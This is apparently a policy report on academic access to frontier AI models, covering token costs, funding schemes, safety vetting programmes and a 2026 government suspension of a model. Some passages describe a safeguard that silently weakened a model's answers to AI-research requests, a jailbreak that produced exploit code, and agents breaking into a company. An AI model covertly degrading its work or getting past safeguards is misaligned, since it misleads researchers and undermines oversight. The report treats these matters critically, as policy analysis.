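A typical seat probably costs OpenAI less than its list price. The price covers use up to a limit, but OpenAI pays only for the computing that subscribers use, and most researchers in its pilot would have stayed within the Plus limits. The price also includes a profit margin of unknown size. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI Compete For More Cost-Efficient AI Models* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accused some rivals of charging "very high margins", although he was promoting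 his own company's cheaper model.

Price cuts are better evidence of a margin. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI announced a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and on 30 July it cut both prices by 80%. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that without the cut, Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Computing costs are unlikely to have fallen that far in five weeks, so either much of the original price was margin or OpenAI was willing to lose money at the new price.

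A free seat can also cost a company more than the computing it uses. Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that frontier access is zero-sum because the companies repeatedly run short of computing power. During a shortage, serving an academic costs the company the revenue from a customer it could have served instead. The cost is little more than electricity if the machines would otherwise be idle. OpenAI also loses money whenever a free seat replaces a subscription someone would have bought.

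### A researcher who runs agents all day

Suppose a researcher's agents read 50 million tokens and write 5 million every working day. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in September 2026, and Anthropic's *Pricing* page still listed those prices in mid-November. At those prices, reading would cost $200 a day and writing $100. Over 250 working days, the researcher would spend $75,000 and a group of ten $750,000.

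This is a plausible amount for one busy agent. The Claude agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested spent less than $250 a day on average over the six days allowed, while their GPT-5.6 Sol agent spent well over $1,000 a day.

Agents read far more than they write because the model has to go through the task's history again at every step, including the instructions, the files and the work so far. Most of that input is the same as it was a minute earlier, so Anthropic offers a discount called prompt caching. It stores the processed text and charges $0.20 per million tokens, instead of $4, each time Opus 5.5 rereads it. Storing new text for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens. If 90% of the input came from this cache and the researcher paid to store the rest, the daily bill would be:

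45 × $0.20 + 5 × $5 + 5 × $20 = $134

If only half the input came from the cache, the bill would be $230. The table applies the 90% assumption to Anthropic's current models.

| Model, with input and output prices per million tokens | One researcher for a day, no caching | One researcher for a day, 90% cached | Ten researchers for 250 days, no caching | Ten researchers for 250 days, 90% cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
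| Claude Fable 5.2 ($8 and $40) | $600 | $259 | $1,500,000 | $647,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 ($4 and $20) | $300 | $134 | $750,000 | $335,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 ($2 and $10) | $150 | $67 | $375,000 | $167,500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 ($0.10 and $0.50) | $7.50 | $3.58 | $18,750 | $8,900 |

The Haiku figures are only for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Anthropic charges five times as much for longer ones, which agents can easily produce.

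With 90% of the input cached, output makes up three quarters of the Opus bill, so further savings would have to come mainly from shorter answers or a cheaper model. Caching saves less when an agent waits for a slow experiment, because the stored text expires and the researcher has to pay to store it again. Anthropic will keep it for an hour, but charges $8 per million tokens.

Switching from Anthropic to another company changes the price little. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Sol at the same price as Sonnet 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon will cost the same as Opus 5.5 when its introductory price ends on 30 November. A university that requires Anthropic to process its data in the United States pays 10% more.

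Many projects need far less. The political scientist with 200,000 parliamentary speeches to classify would need 200 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens if each speech and its instruction come to 1,000 tokens and the model outputs a ten-token label. She doesn't need the answers at once, so she can use Anthropic's batch service, which halves the price. The job would then cost $420 with Opus 5.5, or $10.50 with Haiku 5.5 if the smaller model is accurate enough.

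### Why prices fall while bills rise

The price of a given level of ability has fallen very fast. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions, according to data from the research organisation Epoch AI. In December 2024, a small open-weight model called Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on these questions fell 40-fold a year. For other tests and levels of performance, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The data end in early 2025, and the steepest falls were the most recent, so those rates may not have lasted.

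The price of a token is also a poor measure of the cost of an answer, because newer models often reason at length before replying and the customer pays for the reasoning. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledged this weakness in its earlier data and put the fall in cost at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In its example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to reach roughly 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds.

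*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running models on complete tests instead of the price of single tokens. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the model's price at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. Counting only models that offered the best performance for their price, it estimated that the cost of achieving the same score fell about 5-fold a year on science questions and nearly 12-fold a year on mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was similar, but it was based on 13 data points and was too uncertain to show that the cost fell at all.

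Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model scored highest rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold because each improvement at the frontier may take much more computing. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price falls tenfold but the improvement needs a hundred times as much computing, so the new best result costs ten times as much as the old one. On the science questions, about half the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

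List prices for the best models have both risen and fallen since then. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 for input and $30 for output. Its successor as OpenAI's best model cost $10 and $50, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic both priced their new flagships 20% lower. A lower token price saves money only if the new model doesn't use many more tokens.

People also use AI models more when prices fall. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that mid-tier models deliver about 90% of flagship capability at a sixth of the cost. They are good value for a chemist or historian whose task they can handle. But a researcher who studies the newest model can't substitute a cheaper one, and if she waits a year for its price to fall, it will no longer be the newest.

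Comparing models is expensive for academics. Gundlach and colleagues found that running one widely used software test on some models cost thousands of dollars, and a proper comparison may need several models, several tests and repeated runs. They report that private firms have taken over much of this work because they can afford it, and publish only part of their results.

### What five Erdős solutions cost

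Research is hard to budget for because nobody knows in advance which attempts will work, and failures can be expensive. In a recent project, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved Erdős problems, and Epoch AI had five models attempt each one once, writing their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. Each attempt stopped after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none.

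Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different software. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved five of the problems at least once, and all its attempts used more than $220,000 of computing in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

The individual solutions were cheap, at between $47 and $1,384 each. The 14 successful attempts cost less than $5,100 in total, so more than 97% of the money went on failed ones. A mathematician who budgeted from the successful attempts alone might ask for a grant of $1,000, which would probably be too little to solve anything. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announcements of AI successes in mathematics often leave out both the number of attempts and the cost.

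Requiring Lean probably made the project more expensive. An OpenAI model's solution to an earlier Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. But without Lean, experts would have had to check the proofs by hand.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. A university group could spend a whole grant on one of these problems, only for a company that doesn't pay list price for its own model to solve it first.

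### Who could pay?

AI companies can provide access most cheaply because they pay for the computing, not the list price. A $50,000 award of credits costs Anthropic less than $50,000 if its prices include a margin, whereas a charity would normally pay the full amount. Company awards vary greatly in how long they last. At $300 a day, Anthropic's $50,000 lasts 167 working days, while the $1,000 maximum in OpenAI's Researcher Access Program lasts just over three. The main drawback is that the company decides how much to give and can reduce it, as OpenAI did when it moved new recipients to the Plus limits.

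Research grants give scientists more choice of model. The general rules for US federal grants let a project pay for a service directly if the cost is reasonable, necessary for the work and traceable to the project. Tokens can meet these tests without a special rule, although funders and universities may add their own conditions. An API account used for a single project meets them easily, because the bill shows what the project used. A flat subscription fits less well if the same person also uses it for teaching, email and other grants. Universities usually charge overhead on such costs. At an illustrative rate of 50%, $75,000 of tokens would use $112,500 of the grant.

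Prices also change faster than funders award grants. A scientist who applied in June 2026 might have budgeted for GPT-5.6 Sol, at $400 a day for the 50 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens assumed above, before any caching. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported that by late September GPT-6 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the same work would have cost $150 a day. With GPT-6 Astra, it would have cost $750 a day. Funders would do better to approve a total budget and let researchers choose the model as they go, provided the researchers explain why a cheaper one isn't enough.

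Universities can buy access for everyone at once, so laboratories don't each have to make their own arrangements. The University of California's earlier contract set a minimum of $10 per user per month. At that price, seats for 100,000 people would cost $12 million a year. But cheap seats don't cover heavy API use, and usage-based bills are hard to control. NDTV Profit reports that companies tightened limits on staff use after unexpectedly large bills, including one for millions of dollars in a single month. Large universities may be able to negotiate volume discounts, but small colleges have less bargaining power, so relying on university budgets would widen the existing gap between institutions.

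Only governments are likely to pay for heavy use by a large share of researchers, but even they would struggle at list price. With 90% of the input cached, running Opus 5.5 agents for 100,000 researchers would still cost about $3.4 billion a year. Leicht suggests that countries outside the United States could pay partly in kind, by offering American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. A company that broke the agreement would lose its data centre's power supply. A government could include its universities in such a guarantee, although Leicht's proposal isn't specifically about research.

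Philanthropists can usually move faster than governments. They are also well placed to fund tests of AI companies' models, because a grant from the company being tested could create a conflict of interest. But tokens are a yearly expense, unlike a one-time purchase such as a microscope, so philanthropy is better suited to projects with a clear end than to permanent access for a whole university system.

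### A flat allowance or competitive awards?

No payer is likely to give every researcher as much access as they could use, so someone has to ration it. The companies already do this with prices, usage caps, lotteries and waiting lists. Anthropic's 90-day inactivity rule is meant to free discounted seats for active researchers, but it could penalise a laboratory that has spent those 90 days on fieldwork.

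If the $240 million list price of the 100,000 Pro seats were spent on API use and divided equally, each researcher would get $2,400 a year. That is plenty for the political scientist classifying speeches, but it would pay for only eight days of agents at $300 a day. The same money could support 3,200 researchers at that rate for a full working year, leaving nothing for the other 96,800.

Competitive awards send money where the need is greatest only if reviewers can recognise that need. They also favour universities with grant-writing staff, especially when deadlines are short. Applications for Anthropic's $30,000 awards closed on 15 July, for projects expected to run from 1 September to 1 December, according to DIGIT. A large laboratory could have assigned someone immediately, but a lecturer at a teaching college would have had to fit the project into the autumn term.

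A flat allowance is a fairer starting point because it lets people try an idea before they have results to put in a proposal. This matters most for students and researchers without a track record. Its main fault is that some people will leave their share unspent while others run out. Pooling the allowance across a department would reduce this waste, and Anthropic already pools API credits within a laboratory.

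The best arrangement is probably a modest allowance for everyone, with competitive awards for work that needs more. Applicants could use results from their allowance to show what they need, and a lottery among the sound proposals would reduce the advantage of polished writing. Half of the $240 million would give 100,000 researchers $1,200 each. The other half would pay for 1,600 heavy users at $75,000 a year, or nearly 3,600 if 90% of their agents' input came from the cache.

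## What safety review should academic access require?

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict help with dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, even for researchers who pay full price. Anthropic also restricts some work on building AI models. A researcher who needs restricted help must usually pass a review that the company designed and runs.

Anthropic's restrictions are the easiest to examine because it released one model, with the same weights, under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the models' tests and safeguards, Fable 5 was for general use, while only vetted partners could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a restricted subject, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, normally answered instead. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch.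 That figure covers all customers, and a virologist would presumably trigger the classifiers far more often than a historian.

### Biology and chemistry

The fear is that a model could help someone make a weapon capable of killing very large numbers of people. Anthropic tests for two versions of this danger, which it calls CB-1 and CB-2. In CB-1, the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to produce a known type of weapon. In CB-2, it replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type.

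*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports the best evidence about beginners, a randomised laboratory trial. The researchers gave 153 novices tasks that together resemble producing a virus in a laboratory. Some could use language models and others only the internet. About 5% of the language-model group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the workflow, so the models made no significant difference to the main result.

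So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. When the team pooled the results of the individual tasks, it estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar one with the much stronger models of 2026.

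In June, Anthropic gave a more alarming assessment of Mythos 5. It said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning give them help they could not have got elsewhere. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 abilities. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

Anthropic's strongest evidence came from an exercise in protecting crops. Six biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using language models, and each pair planned a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than all three teams with one. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

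These were plans on paper, and the groups were tiny. In another test, seven chemists with the model did better than three who had only the internet. Five teams also used the model to plan a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic ran most of this testing itself, although outside experts graded some of it. The results show that the model can speed up expert planning, but they can't show how often a plan would work in a laboratory.

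The trial and Anthropic's statement are compatible, because the trial was about beginners at a laboratory bench and the statement is mainly about well-funded experts. The statement is more relevant to universities, because a programme for academics would mostly admit trained people with laboratories, and Anthropic found that its model gave more help to users with more expertise. The same people would also do the most good with the model. Anthropic says that its own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that the model found strong candidates for nine of 14 targets.

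Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 quickly with overly broad safeguards, which switched most requests about biology and chemistry, including legitimate ones, to Opus 4.8. An update in August cut these switches by roughly 85%, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor summarising Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic still limited biologists to its Opus models later that month, so the update probably helped people with casual questions more than working biologists.

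How much the safeguards reduce performance depends on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, of the current pair of models, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific work with a computer and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. On a protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, against 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A biologist would lose little by using Opus instead of Mythos if Opus's safeguards allowed the work, so the safeguards may matter more to her than the choice of model.

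### Cybersecurity and Project Glasswing

In cybersecurity, the fear is that a model will find an unknown flaw in widely used software and an attacker will exploit it before anyone can fix it. The evidence for this risk is stronger than for the risk in biology. A tester can run an attack program and see at once whether it works, and the result doesn't depend on laboratory skill. Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 on tests of writing such programs, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

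Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. In July, Anthropic divided the requests it blocks into two groups. It blocked work that almost always serves crime, such as writing ransomware, for everyone. It also blocked work with legitimate uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability to prove that it is real, but let defenders apply for an exemption. A doctoral student who studies software flaws needs help with this second kind of work constantly.

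Anthropic first dealt with this problem by choosing the defenders itself. In April 2026, it announced Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and gave it only to members of the Project Glasswing programme. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* counts nearly 50 initial partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, while Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) puts the number at about 40. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and telephone companies and healthcare providers.

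Most academics did not qualify because Anthropic selected partners by the damage an attack on their software could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A computer science department may be excellent at finding flaws, but few people outside the university depend on its code. A university hospital might have had a better chance than researchers who study hospital security. Partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

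Restricting a dangerous tool to partners who could repair widely used software was reasonable for a few months. It would be a poor lasting arrangement, because it would exclude academics who find flaws in software they don't own. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right, but argues that the effort would be better spent on repairing systems faster, since open models trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months on one researcher's estimate. If that estimate is right, restrictions mainly allow time for repairs, and academics would help get more repairs done in that time.

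OpenAI responded to similar risks by admitting more people. In April, it added tiers to Trusted Access for Cyber and gave users in the highest tier access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic has since also widened access through its Cyber Verification Program.

Restrictions that name a specific model also go out of date quickly. On Anthropic's own test of multi-step attacks, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6%, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only weeks earlier, to a small set of vetted organisations. It now applies its cyber tiers to Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

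### AI research and the dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic restricts AI research because Claude might help other developers build powerful systems without adequate safeguards. The company said it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

The evidence is much weaker here than in the other two fields. The same system card concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's rate of progress. These findings don't rule out the danger, since a model can help a competitor without replacing its staff, but they are a weak basis for refusing scientists' requests.

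The dispute in June was mostly about secrecy. On 10 June, Willison (2026) quoted the system card's original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The original said that Fable 5 would be less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Its examples were pretraining systems, software for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

People who asked for help with frontier AI development would not have known when the limit applied to them. Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make its help worse without telling the user. For requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, Fable 5 told the user that another model was answering. Anthropic disclosed the general policy of limiting help with AI development in the system card, but its launch announcement described only the other safeguards.

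Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, the limit would have affected about 30% or more of their requests. The real share was probably lower, because companies that build AI models are likely to be heavy users. Even so, the limit could have affected a large part of one laboratory's work.

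Willison objected to a model that silently corrupted its answers to slow research that might conflict with its maker's goals. According to the Stimson Center, AI researchers also saw the policy as an attempt to hold back open-source work and concentrate power in private companies. Undetected changes can also make scientists' results wrong, while a refusal only wastes some of their time. Someone comparing how well models write training software, for example, could have unknowingly published the deliberately weakened answers as Fable 5's true ability.

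Anthropic ended the secrecy on 11 June, two days after the launch. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported the change that day, and Anthropic's revised system card records it. In Claude's apps, an Opus model now answers these requests and the user sees a notice. Through the API, these requests fail with a stated reason unless the customer has arranged for another model to answer.

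Some later accounts get the hidden safeguard wrong. The Stimson Center says the safeguard concerned distillation, but the original system card lists distillation among the safeguards users could see.

Anthropic made the restriction visible but did not lift it. It offers verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but its page for Mythos 5.2 mentions none for AI research, so a safety researcher whose work sets off these classifiers has no programme to apply to. This is why Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

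The feared harm also requires enough compute to build a frontier model, which universities lack. Most academic projects in Hao and colleagues' survey used no more than eight GPUs. Companies adopt academic methods, as they did with FlashAttention, so university research can speed up frontier development indirectly. But universities publish such methods openly, and a rule strict enough to keep companies from using them would have to restrict most research on making models more efficient.

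### How verified access works

Verified access depends on who the applicants are, what they want to do and how well they protect their accounts. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and universities can apply as organisations. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a vulnerability is real. Individual researchers can apply for it with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access, for up to 75 users, allows authorised attacks on systems. Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, covers the riskiest tests of power grids and similar systems, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

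OpenAI described three levels for Trusted Access for Cyber in mid-2026: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, purpose and risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. The last criterion could favour a large security company over a small university group.

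OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out detailed contract terms. Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, was invitation-only at first but was accepting applications by November.

| Programme | Main checks | Duration | Responsibility and removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Identity, type of work and account security, with proof of expertise for attack work | No fixed term | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies |
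| Anthropic, life sciences | Vetting of organisations | None given on the model's page | None given on the model's page |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Identity, purpose, risk and value to defenders | No fixed term | Users must stay within the approved work and have permission to test each system |
| OpenAI, biology | Organisation, research purpose and controls against misuse by staff | No fixed term | The university may have to pay for claims by third parties, and OpenAI may end access without a refund |

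The liability clause could worry a university's lawyers, because the institution must cover third-party claims against OpenAI if someone uses approved credentials in a way that breaks OpenAI's biology terms. The clause exempts government bodies that cannot legally accept it, which may include some public universities, but a private university could be liable for one student's misuse. The institution must also name someone to watch for misuse by insiders, and it must report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours. A professor can't normally accept such terms alone, so the authorisation gap is likely to be wider here than for a free subscription.

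Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access fit universities badly. They describe four kinds of applicant: a company's internal attack team, a security firm, a smaller security firm and a government team. A research group would probably have to apply as an internal team. It would need evidence of the university's security programme, such as a recognised certificate, and would have to run background checks on the people using the model. Academics should find it easy to show their skill, since published research or conference talks count as evidence.

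Only people on the team named in the application may use Red Team Access, which is awkward for a laboratory whose students change every year. The free plan for scientists is a type of Team plan, and Team plans qualify only for Defense Access. On a Team plan, that access applies to every member of the laboratory, whether or not they need it.

Biologists may need an existing relationship with a company to get special access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements, and applicants must ask their account representative for a form. OpenAI admits there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A biologist at a college without an agreement faces the same safeguards but isn't eligible for the program.

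### A proposed three-tier scheme

The company programmes keep most uses open and check people only when they want help in a restricted field. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would instead check people according to how powerful the whole system is. Tier 1 offers deliberately limited models for learning, which anyone may use anonymously. Tier 2 offers models below the frontier for research and development, with stricter checks for stronger models. Tier 3 offers frontier models only to vetted organisations with approved purposes.

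If a system's capability, autonomy, field, intended use and safety record point to different tiers, the highest one applies, so a company couldn't put a frontier model into Tier 1 by calling it a teaching tool.

The scheme would be a step backwards for universities because it assigns research to Tier 2, where the models are weaker than those any academic can now rent for $20 a month. A historian who wanted a frontier model to read old letters would need her institution to pass the Tier 3 review, even though her work has nothing to do with weapons. The scheme would require access in both upper tiers for auditors and for people who test models by attacking them, which would help some of those who study models.

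Its best idea is to take the decision away from the companies and have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, publish the criteria and the evidence required for each tier. This would work just as well if access were restricted by field. A biologist could then apply once to a public body and use the result with several companies, instead of proving her identity and purpose to each one.

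### Could university committees do the review?

Universities already review dangerous biology research. According to the University of Vermont, US health research guidelines require an institution to have a biosafety committee that can approve work on recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Vermont has a separate body for dual-use research of concern. Stanford University's *APB Charge 2024*, which sets out the duties of its biosafety panel, describes such research as a small subset of the life sciences whose results someone could be expected to misuse.

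These committees know things that a company can't easily find out, because the company mostly sees an application form and then the prompts. Committees can visit the laboratory, question the professor, check whether a project makes scientific sense and follow it for years. UMBC, a public university in Maryland, describes a federal policy from May 2025 that required risk assessments both at the proposal stage and throughout a project.

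But biosafety committees mainly supervise physical work. In 2026 NIH, the main US funder of medical research, issued a *Request for Comment* on a new biosafety policy for research involving biohazards. A biologist who asks a model to design a protein but never makes it could fall outside such a policy. A review of AI access would have to begin before any physical work, because the information itself may be dangerous.

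Ethics committees are even less suited to this review. They exist to protect people who take part in research, and a study of malware or of a model's internal states may have no participants. Few of their members could judge whether an attack program is safe to produce. Universities would need new panels for cybersecurity, probably shared between institutions so that small colleges did not have to find their own experts.

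Slow review is another difficulty. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team Access within two weeks, although it says high demand is causing delays. After 18 days, Lavinda still had no decision from her university on an ordinary AI workspace. A committee that meets once a month would be tolerable for a three-year biology project, but too slow for someone who has just found a serious flaw in hospital software.

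The university should vouch for the person, the project and the laboratory, and the company or a public body should judge what the model can do. A biosafety committee's approval could count as evidence in an application for verified access. Anthropic's rules for research credits already include a biosecurity assessment of each application. Neither side should decide alone, because a university may want the prestige and grants that a project brings, and a company has commercial reasons to refuse people who might help its competitors.

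### Shared accounts, theft and copying

Account sharing is the most ordinary risk of giving academics access. Lab members share passwords, students leave without anyone closing their accounts, and visitors borrow computers. If a lab has verified access, one careless member could let a stranger get help from the model that the company meant only for vetted scientists.

The risk of a stolen account grows with the number of people admitted. Suppose an outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of taking over any given account in a year. If takeovers are independent, the chance of at least one among 100 accounts is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. With 10,000 accounts, the company should expect about ten takeovers a year. The true rate is unknown, but the example shows why a company might trust each scientist and still hesitate to admit thousands of them.

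A small programme is also easier to monitor. Anthropic keeps the traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default and says it logs any human access to the data. Its cyber programme requires applicants to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December even Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. These measures suit a programme of a few hundred academics, but participants must accept that the company stores their unpublished ideas and that its staff may read them.

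Theft of the weights would be much worse than misuse of an account. Anthropic wrote in June that a sophisticated and determined state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Verified academics never receive the weights, so giving them access adds little to this risk. Access to the model's internal states could add more, depending on what the company sends back to the researcher. Running the researcher's code on the company's machines, as Shevlane suggested, would limit this risk.

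Copying a model through distillation normally takes a very large number of its answers. A company can watch for this with usage caps and classifiers, and ordinary research would rarely need that many answers. Some studies of model behavior do, but a company could approve a higher limit for a named project. Since companies can manage the risk of copying by controlling volume, it is a poor reason to exclude academics altogether.

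### How strict should the review be?

An ordinary account should be enough for most university research, including most work with open biological data or published software flaws. A review is justified when a researcher wants help that the standard safeguards block. The review and any exemptions it grants should cover only the field where the researcher needs that help, such as cybersecurity or biology.

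For defensive security work, it seems sufficient to confirm the researcher's identity, have the university confirm their employment and require a secure login. A decision should take days. Attack work should also require a written plan, and either permission from the system's owner or an isolated copy to test on. Both companies already ask for much of this, so the main change would be to add a category for university research groups.

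Projects in the most sensitive areas of biology should each get a slower review by a biosafety committee and an outside expert. Approval should last for the length of the project, with a yearly check on who still has access. The current programmes state no fixed term, so a doctoral student cannot tell whether her access will last until she finishes her experiments.

AI research needs the lightest review of the three because the evidence that it causes harm is weak. A company could exempt projects that stay below a stated amount of training compute, and a university could confirm the amount from its own records. The exemption would cover nearly all academic work on small models, but a startup that used a university account to build a competing model would still face review.

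In every field, the company should tell a researcher when a safeguard has changed or blocked an answer, and give a reason when it rejects an application. Anthropic lets rejected cybersecurity applicants apply again after seven days, which helps those who left out a document but does much less for those who met the requirements and disagree with the decision. They would need a way to appeal to someone outside the company.

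## What happens to research when access is withdrawn?

A researcher who has passed every check can still lose the model. The company may retire or change it, or a government may order it offline, as happened to Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch in June 2026. Company decisions are probably the larger problem for published research, because companies routinely retire and change models, while government orders are rare.

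### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

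A laboratory in the middle of an experiment on Fable 5 could wait without knowing for how long, start again on another model, or finish on another model and mix results from the two. A six-day agent run like those of Kirgis and colleagues would have stopped about halfway if it had started on launch day.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was invited to join Project Glasswing, but Techzine reports that the agency then learned it could no longer have access. Some existing members kept access to Mythos Preview, which the order did not explicitly mention.

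### The government's reasons

The government's case rests on a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the government used export controls as a last resort.

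The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon stood to lose if the order hurt Anthropic, so its warning is hard to dismiss as a rival's complaint.

Anthropic first described the findings as a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But when Anthropic tried the tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, said the prompts were designed to support defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

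If Anthropic's tests are right, the order took very little away from attackers. But the tests are the company's own, and it published them 18 days after the government had to decide. A short pause for a new model with unusual hacking abilities seems defensible, but it is harder to defend a letter that, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details of the security concern.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Commerce asking for its evidence and its criteria for restoring access, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, told Axios that "things feel very ad hoc".

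### The terms of return

American companies and government agencies got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use it, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) puts the time offline at 18 days.

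Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to half their weekly limits until 7 July, and after that they needed usage credits.

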